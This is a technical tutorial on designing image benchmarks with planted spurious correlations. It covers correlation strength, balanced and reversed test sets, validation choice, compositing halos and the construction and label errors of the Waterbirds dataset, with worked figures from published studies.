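# Building image benchmarks with planted spurious correlations: pasted backgrounds, pixel-level cues and style transfer

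## What a planted correlation is and why researchers plant one

A planted spurious correlation is a link that researchers deliberately build into a dataset between an image's label and an irrelevant property of the image, such as its background. They use such datasets to test whether an image classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes) relies on relevant features.

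The usual example has two classes, water birds and land birds, and 95% of the training photographs show a water bird on water or a land bird among trees. The classifier labels almost every training photograph correctly, largely by whether the background is water, so it misclassifies a gull in a forest as a land bird.

The bird, with its beak, feet and plumage, is the core feature, the evidence that defines the label. The background is the spurious cue, a property that correlates with the label in training but does not define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue, such as "water in the picture means water bird", and fails when the correlation no longer holds. The correlation strength, p, is the share of training images that have the cue assigned to their class, which here is 0.95.

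"Spurious" has more than one exact definition. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split an image x into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and in testing, while the distribution of the spurious part changes. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, instead let whoever sets the task decide which features are relevant. Any correlation between the label and another feature is then spurious, however strong it is. Someone who wanted to predict habitat from the same photographs could treat the water as the core feature and the bird as the cue. The two definitions agree about the gull in the forest. They differ when the correlation holds throughout the available data,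 because the water is then no longer spurious under the first definition but still is under the second.

Why would a classifier settle on the water at all? Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the model parameters θ that make the average error over the n training images as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

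where ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer on image x_i with label y_i. Nothing in the sum depends on which part of the image led to the answer. A model that goes by the water pays for 5 images in 100, and if water is easier to learn than beaks, training tends to end up there.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning". The paper applies it to problems that others had studied as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. In its smallest example, a three-layer network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images with that layout but does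 no better than guessing when position no longer predicts class. Classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position would all fit the training images, and there may be other rules that do, so test images drawn the same way cannot show which rule the network learned.

Researchers still use several names for this problem, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes three of them in its title. They agree more readily on why it matters. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

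### Why average accuracy hides the fault

A group is the set of images that share one class and one value of the spurious cue. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In a minority group, such as water birds on land, the cue contradicts the training correlation. The invented numbers below describe a classifier tested on 2,000 new photographs with the same mix of groups as the training set.

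| Group (invented numbers) | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Water birds on land (minority) | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Land birds on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Land birds on water (minority) | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All images | 2,000 | 1,912 | 95.6% |

Average accuracy is 95.6%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 40%. The average weights each group by its size, and the two minority groups together make up only 5% of the images, so a rule that ignored the bird and answered from the background alone would get both groups entirely wrong and still score 95%. A model with 95.6% accuracy in each of the four groups would have the same average as the one in the table but would be much better at identifying birds. If the four groups were equally large, the average for the model in the table would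 drop to 74%.

Real gaps can be nearly as wide. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waterbirds dataset, reports that a network with standard training had a test accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The same network classified the training images correctly in every group, including the smallest, which had 56 of the 4,795 images. A large network can memorise that many exceptions without learning anything general about birds, so breaking the training accuracy down by group would not have exposed the shortcut either. Exposing it requires testing the network on minority-group images it has never seen.

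### Why researchers build the data instead of finding it

Spurious correlations also occur without being planted. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. It returned "cow" with a score of 0.99 for cows on an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows by the sea. Measuring such an effect is hard, and the first obstacle is annotation. To fill in a table like the one above, a researcher has to know which cue each image contains, and ordinary photographs rarely come with that information. When Beery and colleagues assembled a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, they needed three to ten online workers per image just to draw boxes around the animals.

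Cues in photographs also vary together. The network that Beery and colleagues trained on the wildlife pictures misclassified 19% of new images from camera locations it had seen in training and 41% of images from new locations. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the relative gap grew. The remaining gap could come from the little background left in the crops, or from differences between locations in lighting, type of camera, viewing angle and mix of species. The experiment was meant to test whether the network generalized to new places, and it shows convincingly that it did not, but it doesn't show which of these properties the network relied on.

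Researchers also can't strengthen or weaken the correlation in photographs that already exist. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has annotated attributes, and researchers often use it with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. But its training set has only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images, and researchers have no way to get more. Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in their test set, which they note was possible only because they generated the images themselves.

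Researchers who plant a correlation can also vary its strength, p, and a steady trend across values of p is much harder to explain away than a single gap in a single dataset. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted cues in small pictures of clothing with p set to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. As p increased, accuracy rose on test images that kept the correlation and fell on test images with the cue assigned at random.

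A model trained on found data can also have no fault to study. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contains fireboats and lifeboats, and the jet of water is a documented shortcut for telling them apart. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on these photographs scored between 99.6% and 100% on held-out images. This left no fault to repair, so the researchers deliberately made the shortcut affect the classifier's performance.

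### Control and validity

One of the two qualities that determine a planted benchmark's value is control, the ability to change the cue and nothing else. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story from animal research in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, although rats barely see colour. The rats were smelling the paint, whose odour changed with its colour, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability vanished. Images can have the same problem. Moving a bird from a lake to a forest can also change how clearly its outline stands out, whether the light on its feathers fits the scene, and what the pixels along the cut edge look like.

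Validity concerns what a failure means, and it has two parts. The first is whether failure on the benchmark shows that the model relies on the intended cue. If dark birds are hard to see against dark forest, low accuracy in that group reflects poor visibility rather than reliance on the background. Dembinsky and colleagues guarded against this mistake by also testing their models on the object without the cue and the cue without the object. With a coloured square in the corner as the cue, a convolutional network with standard training did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even at p = 0.5. This is more direct evidence of reliance on the cue than a drop in accuracy would be.

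There is weaker evidence that failure on the benchmark predicts failure on natural images. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores of mitigation methods, which are training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues. The best method on the pasted birds was the second-worst on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in varied surroundings. This doesn't settle which benchmark is at fault. By the paper's own measure, spurious cues are not the main difficulty in NICO++, so a method could reasonably do well on one and badly on the other. But a good score on the birds doesn't show that a method works well in general.

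Control and validity tend to conflict. Drawings of stars and moons give a researcher nearly total control but look nothing like the images a deployed system would process. Semi-synthetic datasets alter or combine existing images. Barsbey and colleagues think these datasets are popular because they are fairly realistic and still give decent control over the correlation. The categories are loosely defined, though. They class the bird dataset as "naturalistic", although its birds were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from other images.

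In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) object that common benchmarks mostly have two classes and one easily learned cue, whereas real data may contain several cues of unequal difficulty, as well as wrong labels. Researchers also choose the strength of the correlation, so a setting of 95% isn't an estimate of how often water birds appear on water. Dembinsky and colleagues concede that their own benchmark "necessarily simplifies real-world confounding". Despite these simplifications, a model that fails when given one easy cue has a real weakness, but one that passes may still rely on a subtler cue, or on one of several present at once.

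### Three methods, two uses

Researchers make the images in three main ways. Compositing uses a mask of the object's pixels to cut it out of one picture and paste it onto the background of another. Pixel-level methods keep the original scene and add a cue that correlates with the class, such as a colour cast, a patch, a border, noise or a watermark. Style transfer gives a picture the surface texture of another while keeping its outlines, so that a cat can have the skin of an elephant.

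Any of these planted correlations can serve two different experiments. In one, the researcher plants the correlation in the training data, trains a model on it, and then tests the model on images without the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues list several early datasets of this type, including handwritten digits in which a few pixels reveal the class. This experiment tests whether a training procedure produces a model that relies on a given cue at a given strength. It is the one to use for comparing mitigation methods, since every method can be tested with the same cue at the same strength.

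In the other experiment, the researcher takes a model trained without a planted correlation, alters the test images and records whether its answers change. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cat with elephant skin, which the standard networks of the time classified as an elephant. Any correlation behind such an answer came from the model's original training data, and the researcher usually doesn't know how strong it was or which groups were rare. The researcher therefore has to compare test images, matching each altered image with a control that went through the same processing but keeps the original correlation. Otherwise, errors caused by cutting, pasting or repainting would be mistaken for reliance on the cue.

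This second use suits large models that few people can retrain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from questions about pictures that vision-language models (systems that take both images and text) answered incorrectly, apparently because of a spurious cue. To check whether the cue was responsible, the researchers generated new images for each of 194 candidate cases, 3,880 images in all, for about $310.

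A result from one experiment does not carry over to the other. A network may learn to rely on a corner patch when the patch predicts the class, but ordinary training data may never contain such a patch. And a finished model that does not use the patch could learn to do so with brief further training on images where the patch predicts the class.

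## Setting the strength of the correlation and the test sets

The designer of a benchmark with a planted correlation first decides how many images to include for each combination of class and cue value. These counts determine the correlation strength p, the size of the minority groups and the score a model can get from the cue alone.

### Filling the table of classes and cues

With n training images and two classes of equal size, each matching group (water birds on water, land birds on land) gets pn/2 images and each minority group gets (1 − p)n/2. For 10,000 images:

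| p | Images in each matching group | Images in each minority group | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 bits |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.95 | 4,750 | 250 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.98 | 4,900 | 100 | 0.86 bits |

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the cue reduces uncertainty about the class. Two equally likely classes have 1 bit of uncertainty, and the cue removes

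$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

of it. At p = 0.95 that is 1 − 0.070 − 0.216, or 0.71 bits. The measure ignores direction. At p = 0.05 it is also 0.71 bits, because a background that nearly always contradicts the class is as informative as one that nearly always matches it. A benchmark's description therefore needs p as well.

A rule that uses only the cue is right whenever the cue matches the class. If the cue matches in 95% of training images (p = 0.95), the rule scores 95% in training, 50% on a balanced test set, where half the cues match, and 5% on a reversed test set, where 5% match.

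These formulas assume equal classes, which Waterbirds does not have. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the largest Waterbirds training group at 73.0% of the images and the smallest at 1.2%. Equal classes at p = 0.95 would give 47.5% and 2.5%. The listed figures fit a training set with about 77% land birds, since 0.95 × 0.77 is 73% and 0.05 × 0.23 is 1.2%. With that mix, the background carries only about 0.54 bits of information about the class, and a model that always answers "land bird" is right for 77% of the training images. *Change is Hard* lists a spurious correlation, uneven backgrounds and uneven classes as problems in Waterbirds. Any of the three could lower accuracy on the smallest group.

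In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) discard images until the class and cue match in 95% of those that remain, while keeping each class and each cue value close to half of the data.

### Why p does not carry over between class counts

With ten classes and ten cues, random assignment produces a match one time in ten, so p = 0.1 means no correlation. With two classes, the same p would be a strong reversed correlation. And p = 0.5, which means nothing with two classes, is a strong correlation with ten. If the other half of the images are spread evenly over the nine remaining cues, the matching cue is nine times as common in its class as any other. For L equally large classes, the mutual information is

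$$I = \log_2 L + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{L-1}$$

| p | Two classes (1 bit of uncertainty) | Ten classes (3.32 bits of uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits (reversed) | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.74 bits (22%) |
| 0.8 | 0.28 bits (28%) | 1.97 bits (59%) |
| 0.95 | 0.71 bits (71%) | 2.88 bits (87%) |

The percentages make the columns roughly comparable. Yang and colleagues use a similar normalised mutual information to measure spurious correlations across datasets. By this measure, p = 0.5 with ten classes gives about as strong a correlation as p = 0.77 with two.

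If a program assigns the matching cue with probability p and otherwise picks any cue at random, the correlation will be stronger than intended, because the random pick sometimes lands on the matching cue. The real strength is p + (1 − p)/L. With ten classes, a nominal 0.5 becomes 0.55, which is tolerable. With two classes it becomes 0.75, so a control that was meant to be uncorrelated, with cues matching half the time, has a sizeable correlation. Designers can catch this mistake by counting the images for each pair of class and cue in the finished dataset.

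### A ten-class example

Dembinsky and colleagues built their benchmark from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and horses. They mask each garment by keeping every pixel above a brightness threshold, then resize and rotate it at random and paste it at a random place on a photograph. The model has to name the garment.

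Each version of the dataset has one cue: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the category of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the garment's class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. A clean version has no correlated cue.

Every version has 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. One test set keeps the training correlation, and the other assigns the cue at random (p = 0.1). A rule that used only the cue would score 50%, 80% or 95% on the first set, depending on the training value of p, and 10% on the second.

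If the classes are equal in size, each garment has 2,000 training images. At p = 0.95, 1,900 of them have the matching cue, and each of the nine other cues appears in about 11. The random test set has about 50 images for each of the 100 combinations of garment and cue. That is too few for a reliable worst-group accuracy, so average accuracy over the whole set is the better measure.

The type of cue made a large difference to a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with standard training:

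- **Patch.** In the separate tests on cue and garment, the network relied mainly on the patch at every strength.
- **Background.** The network relied mostly on the garment at p = 0.5, on both about equally at 0.8, and increasingly on the background at 0.95.
- **Tint.** Reliance shifted with p in much the same way as for the background. But accuracy on the random test set fell most steeply for the tint and the patch.

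A vision transformer (a newer type of network) already trained on ImageNet did better overall but led to the same qualitative conclusions. The patch may dominate because a coloured square in a fixed corner is one of the easiest cues to find, whereas a network has to tell ships from horses before it can use the background.

The background-only scores may overstate how much the network relies on the background. Dembinsky and colleagues made the images for these scores by filling the garment's region with the average background colour. If the filled region keeps the garment's outline, the network can still recognise a shirt by its shape. For one of their training objectives, they covered the garment with a circle to prevent this.

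The type of cue also affected how well mitigation methods worked. The most effective method added training images of the garment without its surroundings, which raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It helped with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, but less with tints, which also colour the garment. Several gains on the random test set came with losses on the set that kept the correlation. These losses may only mean that the model stopped using a cue that had helped it answer correctly on that set.

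### What p leaves out

At p = 0.5 the network relied mainly on the patch but not on the background, so p alone isn't enough to predict reliance. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). For a two-valued cue and two equal classes, predictivity is p.

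Their first experiments used lists of 100 numbers instead of images. For each example they drew a label of −1 or +1 and two values, a core value z_c and a cue value z_s, from bell curves centred on the same side of zero as the label. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its value has the same sign as the label, and it depends only on μ, the distance of the curve's centre from zero. For ρ = 0.9, μ is 1.28 standard deviations. They then built the input as

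$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where each w is a random direction and each α an amplification. Raising α_s makes the cue more prominent in the input without making it any more predictive.

When the core feature and the cue both had ρ = 0.9, the networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the cue even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The best possible classifier also makes some use of a correlated cue, so Hermann and colleagues counted only the reliance beyond that level. This excess grew with network depth.

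They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. By that rule, a cue with ρ = 0.85 has more influence than a core feature with ρ = 0.9 once its amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's, and a cue with ρ = 0.6 needs about five times the core feature's amplification. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so I wouldn't take these thresholds as predictions for real networks.

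 Linear networks showed no such preference.

The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. The accuracy gap between matching and conflicting images grew far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on the conflicting images. Pasting larger birds therefore makes the benchmark easier even if p stays the same. A designer can also lower the core feature's predictivity by deliberately mislabelling some images, as in Colored MNIST (a set of tinted digits).

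Predictivity and availability are harder to separate when researchers measure availability instead of setting it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from samples of the training data and finds that a cue's availability rises with its correlation with the label.

Another way to compare cues is to make them all equally predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label completely. In a two-cue version, every image of class 1 might be a red square and every image of class 2 a blue triangle. They then tested the networks on all combinations, including red triangles, and scored the answers separately with each cue defining the right answer. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores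 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when shape does, because colour and shape indicate the same class in a third of the combinations.

Colour scored close to 100% for all three types of network. The other cues fell to the 33.3% floor for two of them, while a ResNet still made some use of size, shape and orientation. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. However, no single cue explained their perfect accuracy on images that kept the correlation, which suggests that they also used an unlabelled cue.

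This design has p = 1 for every cue, so the minority groups are empty and nothing in the training data shows that colour is the wrong cue. It measures which cue a network relies on when all of them predict the label perfectly. To test whether a network can learn from exceptions, the designer has to include some by setting p below 1.

The difficulty of the core feature also matters. Müller and Berens trained on three datasets at correlation strengths up to 98%, then reversed the correlation and measured how much mitigation methods improved on standard training. For handwritten digits with stroke thickness as the cue, the methods brought no substantial gain at strengths up to 85%. For chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the cue, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Sex was the hardest of the three cues to read from the networks' internal features, so an unusually easy cue can't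 explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the medical finding was even harder to read. Comparing how easily the cue and the core feature can be read requires a trained model, as does computing K, the statistic that Bell and colleagues proposed for testing finished benchmarks.

### Balanced and reversed test sets

If the cue matches the class in a share q of the test images, a model's accuracy is

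$$A(q) = q\,A_{\text{match}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{conflict}}$$

when the classes are equally large. The invented bird classifier in the earlier table scored 98% on matching images and 50% on conflicting ones, averaged over the two minority groups. Its accuracy, 95.6% on the original mix and 74% with equal groups, would drop to 52.4% on a reversed test set.

Accuracy on a balanced test set can't distinguish a model that uses only the background from one that guesses at random, since both score 50%. On a reversed test set, the random guesser still scores 50%, but the background model drops to 5%. However, a model that had somehow learned to predict the opposite of what the background suggests would score 95% on the reversed set without using the bird. Reporting accuracy for each group avoids both problems.

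Each group needs enough test images for its accuracy to be estimated precisely. A test set of 1,000 images that keeps p = 0.95 has only 25 in each minority group, which gives a standard error of 10 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. A balanced set of the same size has 250 per group and a standard error of about 3 points. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses balanced test sets of 1,000 images after training at a correlation strength of 98%. It reports the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which can be high even when the accuracy for one group is low.

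Müller and Berens tested the same models on the original test set, a balanced one and a reversed one. Their measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. With standard training at a strength of 95%, they found:

| Task | Cue | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Stroke thickness | 96% | 95% | 88% |
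| Fluid around the lungs (X-ray) | Patient's sex | 79% | 79% | 46% |
| Deposits in the retina (eye scan) | Planted image filter | 99% | 92% | 74% |

For the X-rays, the original and balanced scores were the same, and the score collapsed only on the reversed set. But the balanced score was also lower than it could have been, since it rose from 79% to 88% when Müller and Berens repeated the rare combinations in training until the groups were even. A balanced test set can therefore reflect the damage without showing what caused it. The original eye scans had no planted filter, so the 99% shows only that the model can do the task when the cue is absent. The reversed score for the eye scans varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points over five training runs.

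### Choosing the validation set

Researchers use a validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If it has the same correlation as the training set, these choices can favour models that rely on the shortcut. Suppose a second bird classifier scores 95% in all four groups. On validation images with p = 0.95 it gets 95%, slightly below the first classifier's 95.6%, so the researcher keeps the first, which fails on gulls in forests. On a balanced validation set the first classifier gets only 74%, while the second still gets 95%, so the researcher keeps the second.

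Balancing the validation set requires knowing the cue in every image. Designers of planted benchmarks know this, but people working with ordinary photographs usually don't, so a method tuned this way may do worse in practice than its benchmark score suggests. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. The successful methods relied on group labels to select models, but selecting by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no labels for the cue, worked surprisingly well.

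Worst-class accuracy is unlikely to work as a substitute on a symmetric planted benchmark. With equal classes and p = 0.95, a classifier that relies only on the cue gets 95% accuracy on each class, so its worst-class accuracy is 95%. Yang and colleagues classify seven of their 12 datasets as having uneven classes, where a shortcut can hurt one class much more than the other.

Selecting on the test set causes a different problem. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each mitigation objective. Their main text describes choosing the weight with the highest accuracy on the random test set, but an appendix describes tuning on the validation set. If they used the test set, the reported gains are somewhat too high, because the best of five results on the same images is partly due to luck.

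### One cue per class, or several

In the one-to-one designs described so far, each class has its own cue. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of generated dog pictures, introduced many-to-many designs, in which a set of classes shares a set of cues. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) adds that the sets must not overlap, and argues that such correlations can occur in real settings.

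Suppose a benchmark has four equally common birds and four backgrounds. In a one-to-one design at full strength, gulls appear only on beaches, ducks on lakes, owls in forests and larks in fields. The background removes all uncertainty about the species (2 bits), and a rule that uses only the background scores 100% in training. In a many-to-many design, gulls and ducks both appear on beaches and lakes, while owls and larks both appear in forests and fields. The background then removes only 1 bit, and the best rule based on it alone scores 50%.

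A model therefore has to learn something about the birds to do well in training, but it can still use the background to choose between the two pairs and the plumage to choose within a pair. This partial shortcut gives 100% accuracy in training and 0% when the test set swaps the backgrounds of the two pairs. High training accuracy shows that the model uses the core feature for part of the decision, but the rest may still depend on the background.

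Many-to-many tables are also easier to get wrong. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that the many-to-many settings in the Spawrious paper differ from those in its official code. It is safer to count the images in each cell of the released files before relying on the published table.

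## Pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds

Compositing lets a designer create as many images as needed for each pair of class and cue, including pairs that are rare in photographs, such as a pelican in a bamboo forest.

### The procedure

1. Get a mask for every object, either drawn by people or made by a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects automatically).
2. Cut out the object by keeping only the pixels inside its mask. Discard objects that something else partly hides, because the cut-out would have a piece missing.
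3. Choose a pool of backgrounds for each value of the cue. Remove any that already contain an object of either class, since a forest photograph with a duck in it would give the finished image two birds and one label.
4. Set the object's size and position. The simplest choice is to leave it where it stood in its own photograph and scale the new background to fit.
5. Divide the objects and the backgrounds into training, validation and test sources, so that no bird photograph and no lake photograph turns up in more than one of them.
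6. Within each set, pair objects with backgrounds according to the chosen p.
7. Join each pair pixel by pixel and save the class, the cue value and the names of both source files.

People often forget to divide the background photographs between the training and test sets. If a designer pastes 1,000 birds onto 100 lake photographs, each lake appears about ten times, and a large network can memorise the individual lakes. Testing on the same 100 lakes then measures the network's reaction to familiar photographs, which may be much stronger than its reaction to a new lake.

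Step 6 works better with a quota than with an independent random draw for each image. With 1,113 water birds and p = 0.95, a quota always puts 56 of them on land. Independent draws would also average 56, but with a standard deviation of about 7, so the smallest group could easily have 45 or 65 images.

### How the pixels combine

For each pixel, the program computes

$$x = m \cdot f + (1 - m) \cdot b$$

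where f is the pixel's brightness in the object's photograph, b is the brightness of the new background at the same place, and m is the value of the mask. Inside the object m is 1 and the program copies f. Outside it m is 0 and the program copies b. Along the edge a soft mask has values in between. An edge pixel with m = 0.5, f = 200 and b = 40 becomes 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 120. Colour images have three such values per pixel, and the program applies the formula to each.

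The formula requires f to be the brightness of the object alone, but a camera pixel on the edge of a bird records a mix of the bird and whatever is behind it. Suppose the feathers have a brightness of 160 and the sky behind them 240. A pixel that is half feather and half sky has a brightness of 200, the f in the example. Over a forest with a brightness of 40, the correct value would be half of 160 plus half of 40, which is 100. The formula gives 120 because f still includes light from the old sky. Pixels like this all along the edge form a halo around the bird.

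If the object covers a share m of the pixel and the mask gives that share exactly, the error is

$$m(1-m)(o - F)$$

where o is the brightness of the old background and F the true brightness of the object. The error peaks at m = 0.5, where it is a quarter of the difference between the two. For a black cormorant with a brightness of 60 against the same sky, the rim would be 45 too bright.

A hard mask, which has only the values 0 and 1, must treat the edge pixel as either bird or background. Treating it as bird gives 200, which is 100 too bright. Treating it as background gives 40, which is 60 too dark but matches the surrounding forest exactly, so the bird only loses a sliver of its outline. Designers can therefore remove most of the halo by shrinking the mask by a pixel or two, but this also shrinks or removes thin parts such as legs and beaks, which are core features.

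A halo can predict the class. Photographs mostly show water birds in front of water or sky and land birds in front of leaves, so halos tend to be pale or blue around water birds and green around land birds, whatever the new background is. A network could use the halo to classify the minority groups correctly without learning much about birds, which would make it look less dependent on backgrounds than it is. Balancing the backgrounds in the test set wouldn't expose this, since the halos would still be there. The next section describes control images that can catch such effects.

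### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, usually called CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and a mask for each bird. They counted two sets of species as water birds:

- **Seabirds:** albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns.
- **Waterfowl, loosely defined:** gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon.

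All other species count as land birds, including kingfishers, which live by catching fish. The core feature is therefore membership of a list of species, and webbed feet or a long bill are only partial evidence that a bird is on it.

The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. Sagawa and colleagues used the categories *ocean* and *natural lake* for water, and *bamboo forest* and *broadleaf forest* for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

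They started from CUB's own split of 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs and moved a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set. This gives 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports. Each photograph is in only one set, but the sets share species, so the test set contains new photographs of species seen in training.

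| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

The counts add up to 4,795, and the exceptions make up 5% of each class (184 of 3,682 land birds and 56 of 1,113 water birds). The accuracies are from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which trained a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network than the ResNet-18.

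The validation and test sets are balanced, but "average accuracy" on Waterbirds is usually weighted to match the skewed training set. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each of the four groups and weight it by the group's share of the training data. Weighting the figures in the table this way gives 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. A plain average over the test images would be about 86%. Averages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same weights.

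### What follows from a group of 56

Sagawa and colleagues trained in batches of 128 images. On average, a batch contains one or two water birds on land backgrounds, and about one batch in five contains none. During most updates, the network therefore gets almost no evidence against the rule that a forest background means a land bird.

A network can also memorise 56 images, and it does so unless training is strongly limited. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy on the worst training group fell to 35.7% (20 of 56 images). After a single pass through the data, it was 7.1% (4 of 56). Under these limits, the network failed first on the exceptions because they add so little to the average error.

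As a result, standard training does not provide a single baseline on Waterbirds. Its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% after 300 passes through the data, 21.3% with the strong penalty and 6.7% after one pass. Liu and colleagues got 72.6% by choosing the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The gain from a mitigation method that reaches 80% could therefore be 7 points or 73, depending on the baseline.

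Memorising also undermines methods that give small groups more weight. The best known is group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues studied in the same paper. It minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. Once the network has memorised every image, the error is close to zero in all four groups and there is nothing left to rebalance. Group DRO reached 76.9% in the worst group under ordinary settings, but 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% after one pass.

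Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a term C/√n_g to each group's error, where C is a tuned constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group. The term is about eight times as large for 56 images as for 3,498, so training gives more weight to the group whose accuracy is likely to drop the most in testing.

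Some groups are small in the validation set too. Liu and colleagues' method, JTT, trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the images the first got wrong. They tuned it on progressively smaller validation sets. With a tenth of the images (119), worst-group test accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with all 1,199. With a twentieth, it dropped to 76.0%. A validation set of that size has only about seven water birds on land, so a single bird changes the group's validation accuracy by about 14 points.

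Some researchers remove all the exceptions. *AIM* (2025), which trains networks to mask out irrelevant parts of an image, uses both the 95% version and a 100% version in which every training bird is on its matching background. The two versions differ in only 240 training images, which are all the exceptions in the 95% version.

### Errors in the labels and masks

Waterbirds mislabels some land birds as water birds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported this error in *MaskTune*, attributed it to similar species names, and released a corrected version of the dataset. The mislabelled species are the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, all birds of woods or grassland. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes all three in its list of 36 "seabirds". The error probably arose because a text search for "tern", one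 of the names on the list of water birds, also matched "Eastern" and "Western".

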